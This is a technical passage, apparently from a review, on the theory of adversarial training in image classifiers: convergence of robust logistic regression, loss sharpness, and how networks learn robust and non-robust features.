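Li and colleagues also proved convergence to the robust max-margin direction under a maximum-norm budget, but only for very small learning rates. According to Feng and Paudice, the largest learning rate allowed by Li and colleagues' proof shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, that rate is about $10^{-24}$, ignoring constants, which is too small for practical training.

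Feng and Paudice remove the limit. They assume that some direction classifies every perturbed version of every training point correctly, and they use full-batch gradient descent, without minibatches. Starting from zero weights, with any constant learning rate, they prove

$$\left\| \frac{w_t}{\|w_t\|_2} - u(\varepsilon) \right\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{\ln \ln t}{\ln t}\right)$$

The proof splits the weights into a part along $u(\varepsilon)$ and a part perpendicular to it. The first part grows at least as fast as a multiple of $\ln t$, and the second no faster than a multiple of $\ln\ln t$, so the ratio of the second to the first tends to zero. This rate is somewhat faster than the earlier one from Li and colleagues, who bound one minus the cosine of the angle by a multiple of $1/\ln t$, which corresponds to a distance of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$. Again ignoring constants, the old bound on the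 distance after a million steps is 0.27 and the new one is 0.19.

The rate cannot be improved in general, because the two-point dataset attains it. In that dataset, only $x_2$ increases the second weight, and its effect weakens as the weight grows and the model becomes more confident about $x_2$. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$, so the second keeps growing but becomes a smaller fraction of the first. Based on these leading terms, the fraction is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, compared with 0.5 in the standard direction. A real training run would stop well short of (1, 0), so the theorem is a better guide to which way the weights drift than to where they end up.

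Euclidean budgets can speed up convergence. Li and colleagues set the budget just below the largest one the data can withstand, and bring it closer to that maximum for longer planned runs. The attack then keeps the margins small and $p$ large, so the weights grow quickly while their component perpendicular to the limit direction stays bounded. One minus the cosine of the angle falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, compared with $1/\ln T$ in standard training, and the loss on the clean points also falls much faster. In their experiments with small networks that distinguished handwritten 2s from 9s, adversarial training also lowered the clean training loss faster, with the largest advantage in the narrowest network. They say that nobody yet understands why this happens in networks.

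### Weights that swing around zero

The second input of the two-point dataset is a borderline case because its value in $x_1$ equals the budget. If an input is weaker than the budget in every example, each step pulls its weight towards zero, as in the earlier one-step example, but with a constant learning rate the weight doesn't stop at zero.

With the weak input of 0.1 from that example, the same budget of 0.2, a learning rate of 1 and $p$ held at 0.3, a positive weight falls by 0.03 at each step. When the weight is negative, the attacker instead raises the input to 0.3, and the weight rises by 0.09. A weight that starts at 0.02 therefore cycles through −0.01, 0.08 and 0.05 before returning to 0.02. In actual training, $p$ shrinks as the stronger weights grow, and the swings shrink with it.

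While a weak weight is away from zero, the attacker can use it to lower the margin by more than the weight itself adds. One such weight does little harm. Feng and Paudice build a dataset in which a huge number of them swing together. It is a single example,

$$x = (2, \; 1/q, \; \ldots, \; 1/q), \qquad q = 4T^2$$

with one strong input and $q^2 = 16T^4$ weak ones, where $T$ is the number of training steps they want to spoil. The budget can be anything below 2, provided $T$ is larger than $64/\varepsilon$. For a budget of 1 and $T = 65$, there are about 286 million weak inputs, each of size 1/16,900.

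The first step starts from zero weights, where the attack has no effect, so every weak weight becomes slightly positive. Together they bring the margin under attack to about $-8{,}450\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is not very small, $p$ is then almost 1, and the next step moves all the weak weights to nearly $-\eta$. They keep swinging back and forth together. Over 65 steps the strong weight can add at most $260\,\eta$ to the margin, while at the end the weak weights still subtract at least $2{,}112\,\eta$. A very small learning rate makes the swings harmless, but then the strong weight can't grow enough in 65 steps.

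Either way, the loss after $T$ steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on the budget. For a budget of 1, the constant in the proof is only about 0.005, whereas the loss at zero weights is 0.693. But the argument gives a much stronger bound for longer runs. With $T = 10{,}000$, the final loss is still above 0.66 for every constant learning rate, so the trained weights do little or no better than zero weights.

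Consistent with the convergence theorem, the loss on any one of these datasets eventually goes to zero, roughly as $1/t$, but a larger $T$ gives a dataset on which it takes longer to start. No guarantee can therefore cover all such datasets at once, even though they have the same Euclidean length, $\sqrt{5}$, and the same robust margin, $2 - \varepsilon$. Standard logistic regression does have such guarantees. Feng and Paudice cite a result by Wu and colleagues (2024) that a suitably large constant learning rate brings the standard loss down to roughly $1/T^2$.

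The construction is too large to describe any real dataset. The smallest $T$ the theorem allows is 33, which requires 19 million inputs.

At any constant learning rate, the same data also make the adversarial loss keep rising from time to time, forever, as mentioned earlier. In standard logistic regression, by contrast, Wu and colleagues showed that the loss may rise at times early on but never does after a certain point. This half of the theorem is easier to take seriously. Feng and Paudice again assume many weak inputs, but their proof uses only mild conditions. With a budget of 1, nine weak inputs of size 1/3 and one strong input of size 2 satisfy them. The rises occur even between points where the loss has an ordinary gradient, so a bad choice among tied attacks cannot be the cause. They also get smaller over time because the loss tends to zero.

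### From linear models to deep networks

None of these theorems applies directly to a deep network. The proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst-case loss and on convexity in the weights, and a deep network has neither. The theorems also describe the end point as a direction, which is meaningful for a linear model because its weights define the decision boundary. In a deep network, many different weight vectors give the same function, and Li and colleagues point out that margin still lacks a proper definition there.

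In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the linear analysis carries over to deep networks. They first proved, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, that the set of robust solutions can only shrink as the adversarial budget grows, and that beyond some budget zero weights are optimal, so the model gives every input the same output. Both results rely on convexity, and Liu and colleagues state that neither holds for deep networks.

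Liu and colleagues still saw something similar in their experiments, which followed the first 2,000 updates of ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the weights moved more slowly from their starting values, and the robust training error took longer to fall. In some runs with large budgets, training failed and the network gave the same output for every input. One route to this failure is specific to ReLU networks. A unit that outputs zero for every training input is immune to attack, so adversarial training tends to favour such dead units. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes through it and the earlier layers stop learning. Liu and colleagues saw this mostly in narrow networks with large budgets.

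A good solution can exist even when training gets stuck in this way. Liu and colleagues started with a small budget and gradually raised it to the target. On MNIST, with a final budget of 0.4, this cut the error under PGD attack from 8.6% to 6.6% and the error on clean images from 1.6% to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, robust error fell only from 55.0% to 53.5%. Each comparison used the same final objective, so the path through weight space affected where training ended.

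### Kinks in the loss

Liu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to kinks in the adversarial loss. They illustrate this with one weight $\theta$, one input of 1 and the loss $\ln(1 + e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst input is $1 + \varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1 - \varepsilon$ when it is negative. At a budget of 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as $\theta$ passes zero. At 1.2, the jump is larger, from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss rises on both sides of zero and the best weight is zero.

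For general networks they prove a bound on how much the gradient can differ between two nearby settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon B$$

Here $L_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial loss. $A$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and $B$ limits how fast it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two weight settings approach each other, but the second does not. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can change which perturbation is the worst attack, making the gradient jump. The proof assumes a network without the kinks that ReLU introduces, although Liu and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to ReLU networks.

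They looked for these switches in trained CIFAR-10 networks by moving the weights a short way in two opposite directions and comparing the PGD perturbations at the two places. The perturbations were almost the same along a random line, but along the line where the loss curves most, they differed greatly and the robust error rose sharply. The gradients at the end of training also fit this account. Over the last 2,000 updates, the minibatch gradients were close to zero in standard training but stayed large in adversarial training, so the adversarially trained weights had not settled when training stopped. Larger perturbation budgets gave larger gradients.

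### Sharpness along the path

The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature in any direction of the weights, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness limits the learning rate. On the quadratic loss $\frac{s}{2}\theta^2$, which has sharpness $s$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta s$. If $s$ is larger than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and a sharpness of 210 would multiply $\theta$ by −1.1 at each step.

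In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that standard training with full-batch gradient descent reaches this threshold. The network's sharpness rises steadily to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice repeated such runs with adversarial training. They used squared loss and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes to train four small networks with between 293,000 and 854,000 weights: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer. They used one-step attacks with maximum-norm budgets of 2/255 to 4/255 or Euclidean budgets of 28/255 to 112/255.

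Their standard runs showed the expected pattern, except for the fully connected network at the smallest learning rate, 0.005. In the adversarial runs, sharpness also rose at first, but then began to oscillate and drifted downwards, ending far below $2/\eta$ in their leading example. The adversarial loss fell almost steadily while sharpness rose. When sharpness began to oscillate, the loss did too, though it kept falling overall. They found the same two stages when they used PGD attacks, 600 or 800 images, or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

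Feng and Paudice tested whether sharpness stays low simply because the attack, and therefore the loss being minimised, changes at every step. They replaced the attack with small random perturbations for the convolutional network, and sharpness then behaved as in standard training. The downward drift must therefore come from the way the perturbations respond to the weights, although the control covers only one of the four architectures.

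A model with two weights suggests how this could work. Its weights are $a$ and $b$, its prediction for an input $z$ is $b(a + z)$, and it is trained on one example with $z = 0$ and target 0. The loss is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. Without an attack, the prediction is $ab$, so the loss is zero when either weight is zero. Ahn and colleagues had already shown that, from a suitable starting point, gradient descent brings $a$ to zero and leaves $b$ large. The sharpness at that solution is $b^2$, which ends up just below $2/\eta$.

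With an attack, $a = 0$ is no longer enough, because shifting $z$ by $\varepsilon$ still causes an error of $\varepsilon |b|$ unless $b = 0$. In the proof, $|a|$ first falls below a small multiple of $\sqrt{\eta}$ and stays there, and then $b$ shrinks steadily to zero. The sharpness at the end is $(|a| + \varepsilon)^2$, which is at most of order $\eta + \varepsilon^2$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.01 and both $a$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.1, the sharpness is 0.04, compared with a threshold of 200. Because $b$ is also the slope of the prediction with respect to the input, the attack makes the prediction in this model less sensitive to the input, and the loss becomes flatter in the weights as a result. Feng and Paudice leave open whether a general mechanism of this kind operates in real networks.

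The downward drift seems to conflict with an earlier result from Liu and colleagues. They measured the 20 largest curvatures of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and found that larger budgets led to sharper minima, even after correcting for the overall scale of the loss. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) makes the same claim for a simple linear classifier.

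The choice of loss may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss. For a single example in logistic regression, the sharpness is $p(1-p)\|x\|_2^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so it approaches zero as the model becomes confident. An attack makes the model less confident, which keeps the loss curved. For the input (2, 0.1) with weights (5, 5) and an attack budget of 0.2, the attacked loss is about six times as sharp as the clean one. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), where the model is unsure with or without the attack, it is about a tenth less sharp. The curvature of squared loss in a linear model depends only on the inputs, not on how well the model fits them. Liu and colleagues may therefore have partly measured how much less confident a network is under a stronger attack.

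Liu and colleagues compared finished networks trained with minibatches, whereas Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness against $2/\eta$ during single full-batch runs. Feng and Paudice also used maximum-norm budgets of at most half the usual 8/255. The downward drift they found is therefore well supported for small networks with squared loss and weak attacks, but it may not occur in typical adversarial training.

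## What features does a network learn with and without adversarial examples?

A linear model learns only how much weight to give each input, while a network with hidden layers also learns its own features. Each hidden unit, or neuron, responds most strongly to inputs that align with its weight vector, so the weights define the pattern it detects. If a network relies on non-robust features, they must be encoded in these vectors. Several theories explain how gradient descent learns these features and how adversarial training removes them. Their proofs cover only two-layer networks on artificial data, so the experiments on real images matter as much as the theorems.

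### Weights near their random start

A wide network with random starting weights can be vulnerable to adversarial examples before any training. Training can then fit the data while hardly changing any single neuron, because many tiny changes add up. Theorists call this lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that such networks stay vulnerable. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with $m$ hidden neurons, on inputs with $d$ coordinates and length 1, when each neuron's weights move by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$ during training. With high probability, one gradient step on the input, of length about $1/\sqrt d$, then flips the prediction. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the length of that step is a constant times 1.8% of the input's length.

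The proof uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. The gradient's length is proportional to $\sqrt d$, because the random weights contribute to it in every direction. The gradient barely changes over a step of length $1/\sqrt d$, so a step of that length along it changes the output by a constant amount. The output itself is only of constant size, so a suitable multiple of that step reverses its sign.

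All of this holds however the weights were trained, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights within the allowed distance, including any that adversarial training might reach.

It also requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. Ignoring constants, such a width exists only when inputs have at least three million coordinates, although Wang and colleagues report that attacks of this size also worked on the two-layer networks they trained. A bigger limitation is that useful networks leave the lazy regime. In the same experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights moved further from their initial values. Lazy training therefore can't explain why networks that learn features from the data are still so easy to attack.

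### Feature averaging

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies which features networks learn when their weights change a lot during training. The data form $k$ clusters, whose centres are orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt d$. Each data point is a cluster centre plus random noise of about the same length. Some clusters are labelled 1 and the rest −1. Half of the network's neurons add to the score and the other half subtract from it.

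Gradient descent drives every positive neuron towards the same vector, an equal mixture of all the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron towards the corresponding mixture of negative centres. It does not find one good solution, in which each neuron has its own cluster. Each positive example that activates a positive neuron adds a multiple of itself to that neuron's weights, and because every positive cluster has the same label, the label does not favour any one of them.

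The mixture classifies clean data almost perfectly, but an attacker can move an input along all the cluster centres at once. In an example with 3,072 input dimensions, five positive clusters and five negative ones, each centre has length 55. The attacker starts from an input at a positive centre, subtracts a tenth of every positive centre and adds a tenth of every negative one. This halves the positive neurons' response and raises the negative neurons' response from zero to the same level, so the score is about to change sign. The perturbation has length 17.5, about a third of the length of the noise that has little effect on the network. If each neuron detected one cluster and stayed at zero below half its full response, the shortest successful attack would have length 39. The ratio between these two lengths grows with the square root of the number of clusters.

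Li and colleagues prove that finer labels remove the problem. When a network is trained to predict the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the two-class predictions derived from the network's output are about as robust as the data allow. This robustness also depends on gradient descent's implicit bias, because a network that mixes the centres can predict every cluster correctly and still be as fragile as before.

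To test this on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A ResNet18 trained on all ten labels was more robust on the two-group task than one trained on the two group labels. The same happened on MNIST when the task was to separate odd from even digits.

Ignoring constants, the proof requires ten billion input dimensions and ten million examples for ten clusters, far more than these experiments had. A simulation with 3,072 input dimensions and 1,000 examples still produced the averaging, so the proof's conditions are probably stricter than necessary. It is harder to explain why standard CIFAR-10 models, which already train on ten labels, are still not robust. Averaging can explain this only if each class contains many clusters that the dataset doesn't label, such as frogs in different poses.

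### How dense mixtures build up

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) presents a theory in which most of what a neuron learns in standard training is already robust, and a small remainder makes the network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Their data model, called sparse coding, treats an image as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i M_i + \xi$$

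The patterns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_i$ are non-zero in any one image. The noise $\xi$ can be longer than the signal. The label is the sign of $\sum_i w_i^\star z_i$, where the weights $w_i^\star$ are similar in size, so every pattern affects the label about equally.

Training begins from small random weights, so by chance some neurons align slightly better with one pattern than with the others. That alignment grows fastest during training, until each of these neurons mostly detects one pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a lottery because the random starting weights determine which pattern a neuron learns.

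Once the neurons have specialised, the loss starts to fall and a second process begins. The direction $\sum_i w_i^\star M_i$, which contains a little of every pattern, always correlates with the label, because the label is the sign of the matching sum. Using this direction alone would fail, since the noise would drown it. But gradient descent follows the local slope without checking whether a direction would work on its own, so each neuron accumulates some of it. Up to scale, the weights of a neuron that has specialised in pattern $j$ become

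$$w \approx M_j + c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} w_i^\star M_i$$

with $c$ roughly constant. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. Their analysis implies that it would build up even in neurons that started as pure patterns.

Suppose a neuron has coefficient 1 on its own pattern and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. On an input with 10 active patterns of unit size, the other patterns add at most 0.1 to the neuron's response. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 10,000 patterns, changes each by only 0.005, but every change raises the response, so together they add 0.5.

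A perturbation of length 0.5 along the neuron's own pattern would move this neuron just as far. The mixture makes the network vulnerable because all the neurons share it. Suppose each of the 10 active patterns has its own neuron and thresholds keep all the other neurons at zero. The dense perturbation then moves the total score by 5. If the active patterns have random signs, the score is typically around 3, so this reverses most predictions. With pure weights, the same perturbation would move the score by only 0.05. The most effective perturbation of the same length would then change only the 10 active patterns, moving the score by 1.6.

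The mixture of features a network learns depends on the data, not on the random initialization, so independently trained networks learn nearly the same mixture. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed.

### What adversarial training removes

The mixture has almost no effect on the output for clean images, so training on them doesn't reduce it. Attacked images contain a little of every pattern with the wrong sign, and a gradient step on them reduces the weights on those patterns, as it did for the weak feature in the earlier linear example. Allen-Zhu and Li call the result feature purification. They claim that adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each existing feature, rather than learning new features or discarding old ones.

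They prove this for two-layer networks with slightly more neurons than inputs, a number of training examples polynomial in $d$, and a small learning rate. In the main version of the theorem, $k$ is $d^{0.36}$. After standard training, the error is close to zero on clean data but close to 100% under a Euclidean attack slightly smaller than $1/\sqrt k$. This would hold even with unlimited data and much longer training, so overfitting is not the cause. Adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack then brings the error close to zero under any attack of a suitable size in this range, not only the one it trained on. It changes the weights by a vanishing fraction of their length.

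To simplify ordinary training, the proof keeps the output weights fixed, raises the neurons' thresholds on a set schedule, and starts adversarial training from a network that has already finished standard training. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the last simplification on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a larger version of ResNet-18. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 45.7% robust accuracy and 71.6% clean accuracy when it started from random weights, and 46.0% and 73.7% when it started from clean-trained weights.

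Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification inside this network. They picked a layer, kept the earlier layers at adversarially trained weights, and reset the rest to random values. They then trained the reset layers on clean images and afterwards on adversarial ones. The theory predicts that both kinds of training move a neuron's weights far from their starting values, but that the clean and adversarial versions stay close to each other. As a rough guide, each version's correlation with the starting weights should be below 0.2, and the correlation between the two versions above 0.8. They report this pattern in ResNet-34 and in AlexNet, an older and simpler network. After the clean stage, robust accuracy was 0% even though the earlier layers had kept their robust weights. Also as expected, adversarial perturbations against clean-trained networks took many features to reconstruct, while those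 against adversarially trained networks took fewer.

Two choices in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments weaken the evidence that adversarial training purifies features rather than replacing them. They stopped the final stage as soon as its accuracy matched that of the first, because neurons can change much more in a longer run and even swap roles. They also started the adversarial stage from the clean weights, which makes the two versions more alike. The experiments show that a small change is enough to make a clean-trained network robust, but not that ordinary adversarial training, which usually starts from random weights, finds nearly the same features. Allen-Zhu and Li add that natural images have much richer structure than sparse sums, so real non-robust mixtures may not simply be dense.

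### Which features come first

In the purification theory, every neuron has a robust and a non-robust part. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead give each class two separate features and study which one the network learns. The robust feature is strong but appears in few of an image's patches, like a cat's ear, while the non-robust feature is faint but appears in many, like a texture that looks like noise to a person.

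Their network applies the same small filters to every patch, and its activation function is cubic near zero. As a result, a weight that starts small grows in proportion to its own square. If $A$ is the weight on the robust feature and $B$ the weight on the non-robust one, then early in standard training

$$\Delta A \propto A^2 \sum_{p} \alpha_p^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2 \sum_{p} \beta_p^3$$

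where $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ are the strengths of the features in the patches where they appear. The table uses the numbers from Li and Li's simulation, which had 16 patches and a budget of 1.2 in the maximum norm.

| | Robust feature | Non-robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| Patches containing it | 1 | 15 |
| Strength in each patch | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of cubed strengths, clean | 8 | 15 |
| Strength left after a full attack | 0.8 | none |
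| Sum of cubed strengths, attacked | 0.51 | 0 |

Squaring the weights magnifies the difference between the growth rates of 8 and 15. If both weights start at 0.01 and the steps are small, the robust feature's weight has reached only 0.021 when the non-robust feature's weight reaches 1. The network then classifies the training images correctly, so the gradients shrink and the robust feature's weight never catches up. An attacker can replace the faint, non-robust feature in every patch with another class's feature, without knowing anything about the trained network.

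Adversarial training starts almost the same way. Li and Li's attack takes one step proportional to the input gradient and clips it to the budget, so the attack is small while the weights are small. Once the non-robust weight has grown enough, the attack cancels the non-robust feature and the weight stops growing. The robust feature is stronger than the budget, so no attack within the budget can remove all of it, and its weight keeps growing. In the simulation, this change came around epoch 150 of 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

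This attack may partly cause the early non-robust phase. FGSM and PGD ignore the gradient's size, so they can use the full perturbation budget even early in training. In Li and Li's model, that should suppress the non-robust feature from the start. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

The order of learning also depends on Li and Li's assumptions about the data. With seven non-robust patches instead of fifteen, the second sum would be 7, and the growth equations would favour the robust feature even in standard training. The theory therefore needs evidence that real images contain faint, widespread features whose combined effect on learning is greater than that of the strong ones. Results from networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples support the more limited claim that faint features can generalise.

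Li and Li's test on real images gives weaker support. They built two versions each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN by making new images that match the originals in a trained network's internal representation. They used a standard network for the "non-robust" version and an adversarially trained one for the "robust" version. They then trained new networks on the original data and measured their accuracy on both versions during training. Networks given standard training were more accurate on the non-robust version, and adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust version relative to the non-robust one. But the test is partly circular, because each version preserves the features that the corresponding kind of training had already picked out.

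### Features that adversarial training may miss

If a network learns dense mixtures along with new features, learning a feature can temporarily make the network easier to attack. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarial training can therefore leave useful features unlearned, and that this partly explains why it lowers clean accuracy.

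They suppose that every class has two features. Of its images, 60% show both, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. The network learns one feature before the other, say the first. In standard training, learning the second can only help, because the network can then classify the images that show only that feature. In adversarial training, the network could already handle the images that show both features, but the second feature's mixture also gives the attacker a new way to disturb them.

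With the values that Zhou and Pei choose, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class from 0 to 0.20 on attacked images that show only that feature, but lowers it from 0.52 to 0.21 on attacked images that show both features. Images that show both are three times as common, so learning the second feature raises the average error by 0.15, and training to reduce that error does not lead the network to learn it.

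The same formula implies that having the second feature would lower the average error by 0.12 if it were as thoroughly purified as the first. Adversarial training could therefore miss a better solution because the first steps towards it raise the loss.

The argument is plausible but not rigorous. Zhou and Pei set the strength of the mixtures by hand and combine two theories that use different models of the data. They also treat $k$ as the number of classes, although in Allen-Zhu and Li's formula it is the number of active patterns. To support the argument, they report higher clean and robust accuracy when a clean-trained network helps set the labels for adversarial training. But softer or more accurate labels could help for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't show that missed features were the problem.

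### When the features form

Two studies from 2022 used the tangent kernel to follow features during training on real images. For a network with output $f$, the kernel compares two inputs through their gradients:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A small gradient step on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x, x')$. If the kernel stays fixed, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of $\nabla_\theta f(x)$, and training only adjusts the weight on each feature. If the kernel changes, training is also changing the features.

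Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet18 networks for 100 epochs and computed the neural tangent kernel on 500 training images at points during training. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the kernel came close to its final form within 30 epochs in both standard and adversarial training, but the two kinds of training produced different final kernels. When they switched a network from standard to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, though much less than it had in the first epochs. These runs used a perturbation budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the adversarial kernel took longer to settle.

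They then measured how robust the features are by themselves. They froze the features of a partly or fully trained network, discarded its predictions, and fitted a new linear model on those features. The table gives the new model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training of the same network gave 51.8%.

| Source of the frozen features | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on adversarial examples |
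|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 epochs of standard training | 41.4% | 76.2% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 55.5% | 57.5% |

The first row agrees with the theories. Wang and colleagues proved that networks whose weights stay close to their random initialization are vulnerable however they are trained, and Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a fixed tangent kernel from random weights can't be robust on the data they studied. In the last row, the model is fitted only on clean images but is robust because it uses features learned through adversarial training. Ten epochs of adversarial training were enough for this, and the linear model reached 62.1%.

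The middle row is surprising because the standard network that supplied those features has no robust accuracy itself. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network isn't robust because it has almost fitted the training data by epoch 30, while its kernel is still becoming robust, so most of what it computes comes from earlier, less robust features.

These accuracies may be too high because Loo and colleagues measured them with PGD, an attack designed for ordinary networks, and they warn that its strength against these linear models is unproven. The 76.2% figure is far above ordinary adversarial training at the same budget, so it should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. The robustness was also easy to lose. When they let the features change during the second stage, accuracy fell from 62.1% to about 45%, although the kernel had barely changed.

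Tsilivis and Kempe, in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use the kernel's eigenvectors to split it into features. With a fixed kernel and squared loss, training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$ fits a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$. When a component with eigenvalue 100 is 86% fitted, one with eigenvalue 1 is only 2% fitted. When the task was to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the robust features tended to have the largest eigenvalues. Very wide networks therefore learn the robust features first, then gain accuracy and lose robustness as they learn the non-robust ones.

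This is the reverse of the order in Li and Li's theory, but the two results describe different situations. In Li and Li's model, the network starts with tiny weights, which lets one feature outgrow another. Tsilivis and Kempe's ordering assumes a fixed kernel, so no feature can speed up its own growth. They also use a low standard for robustness, counting a feature as robust if an attacker can't reduce its accuracy to zero. This helps explain why they found that keeping only a standard model's robust features doesn't make a robust classifier.

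If a network's existing robust features aren't enough, adversarial training has to do more than drop the non-robust ones. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernels of ordinary networks and found that adversarial training gave the robust features much more weight, but also turned the kernel towards new ones. This conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features. However, Allen-Zhu and Li measure features by a single neuron's weights, while Tsilivis and Kempe use the gradients of the whole network. Both observations may be correct, because small changes to many neurons could add up to a new direction in the kernel.

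## Do adversarial examples affect some layers more than others?

Most of the feature theories deal with networks that have a single hidden layer, while ordinary image classifiers have 18 or more layers. An adversarial example affects every layer, but how much it changes each one depends on how the attack alters the signals passing through that layer.

### The gradient within one layer

Let $a^{(l-1)}$ be the activations entering layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ its weight matrix, $h^{(l)} = W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)}$ their product, and $\phi$ the activation function. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts at the loss and works back through the layers. For each layer it computes an error signal $e^{(l)}$, the slope of the loss with respect to $h^{(l)}$:

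$$e^{(l)} = \phi'(h^{(l)}) \odot \big(W^{(l+1)\top} e^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad \nabla_{W^{(l)}} L = e^{(l)}\, a^{(l-1)\top}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The gradient for a single weight is therefore the activation entering it times the error signal at the unit it feeds. If an attack changes the activations by $\Delta a$ and the error signal by $\Delta e$, the gradient changes by

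$$e\,\Delta a^\top + \Delta e\,a^\top + \Delta e\,\Delta a^\top$$

In the first layer, $\Delta a$ is the perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, the perturbation to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. If the image's values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, the image has a length of about 28, so the input to the first layer changes by at most about 6%. By the last layer, a successful attack has changed the activations enough to alter the prediction.

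An adversarial example can greatly change the error signal in every layer, because backpropagation carries the signal from the output back through the network. With cross-entropy loss, the signal at the output is the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct class. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.01, the entry for that class goes from −0.01 to −0.99, so backpropagation starts with a signal about a hundred times larger.

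The two changes can work against each other. Suppose we give the earlier linear classifier a second layer that multiplies the score by a single weight of 1. The attack on the input (2, 0.1) raises $p$ from 0.259 to 0.299, which strengthens the error signal in both layers by 16%. But the attack also lowers the score entering the second layer from 1.05 to 0.85, so the update to the second layer's weight falls from 0.272 to 0.254. The first layer's weights get the same updates as in the earlier example.

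In a ReLU network, an attack can also switch units off. A unit that is off outputs zero and receives no gradient, so the example stops changing the weights into and out of it. These are the effects of a single example, but the contributions of many examples may add up in one layer and cancel in another.

### Depth and shrinking weights

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki studied how these signals change with depth in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (2023). Mean-field theory describes very wide networks with random weights. Each unit adds up so many random contributions that the total is close to Gaussian, and the theory only has to track its variance. If the layers have width $N$ and weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, the mean squared gradient $\chi$ with respect to a ReLU layer's activations follows

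$$\chi^{(l)} = \omega\,\chi^{(l+1)}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}$$

The gradient stays the same size from layer to layer when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, but only 0.5% of the squared gradient remains after 50 layers when $\omega = 0.9$.

To the ordinary loss, Kumano and colleagues add the largest change in the network's output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. This resembles TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the clean and attacked predictions. For a plain ReLU network with $L$ layers, they show that the added term is at most

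$$\varepsilon\,\beta\left(\frac{1}{2LN}\sum W^2\right)^{L/2}$$

where the sum runs over all the weights, and $\beta$ depends on the choice of norms and the numbers of inputs and outputs. Their analysis then replaces the term with this bound.

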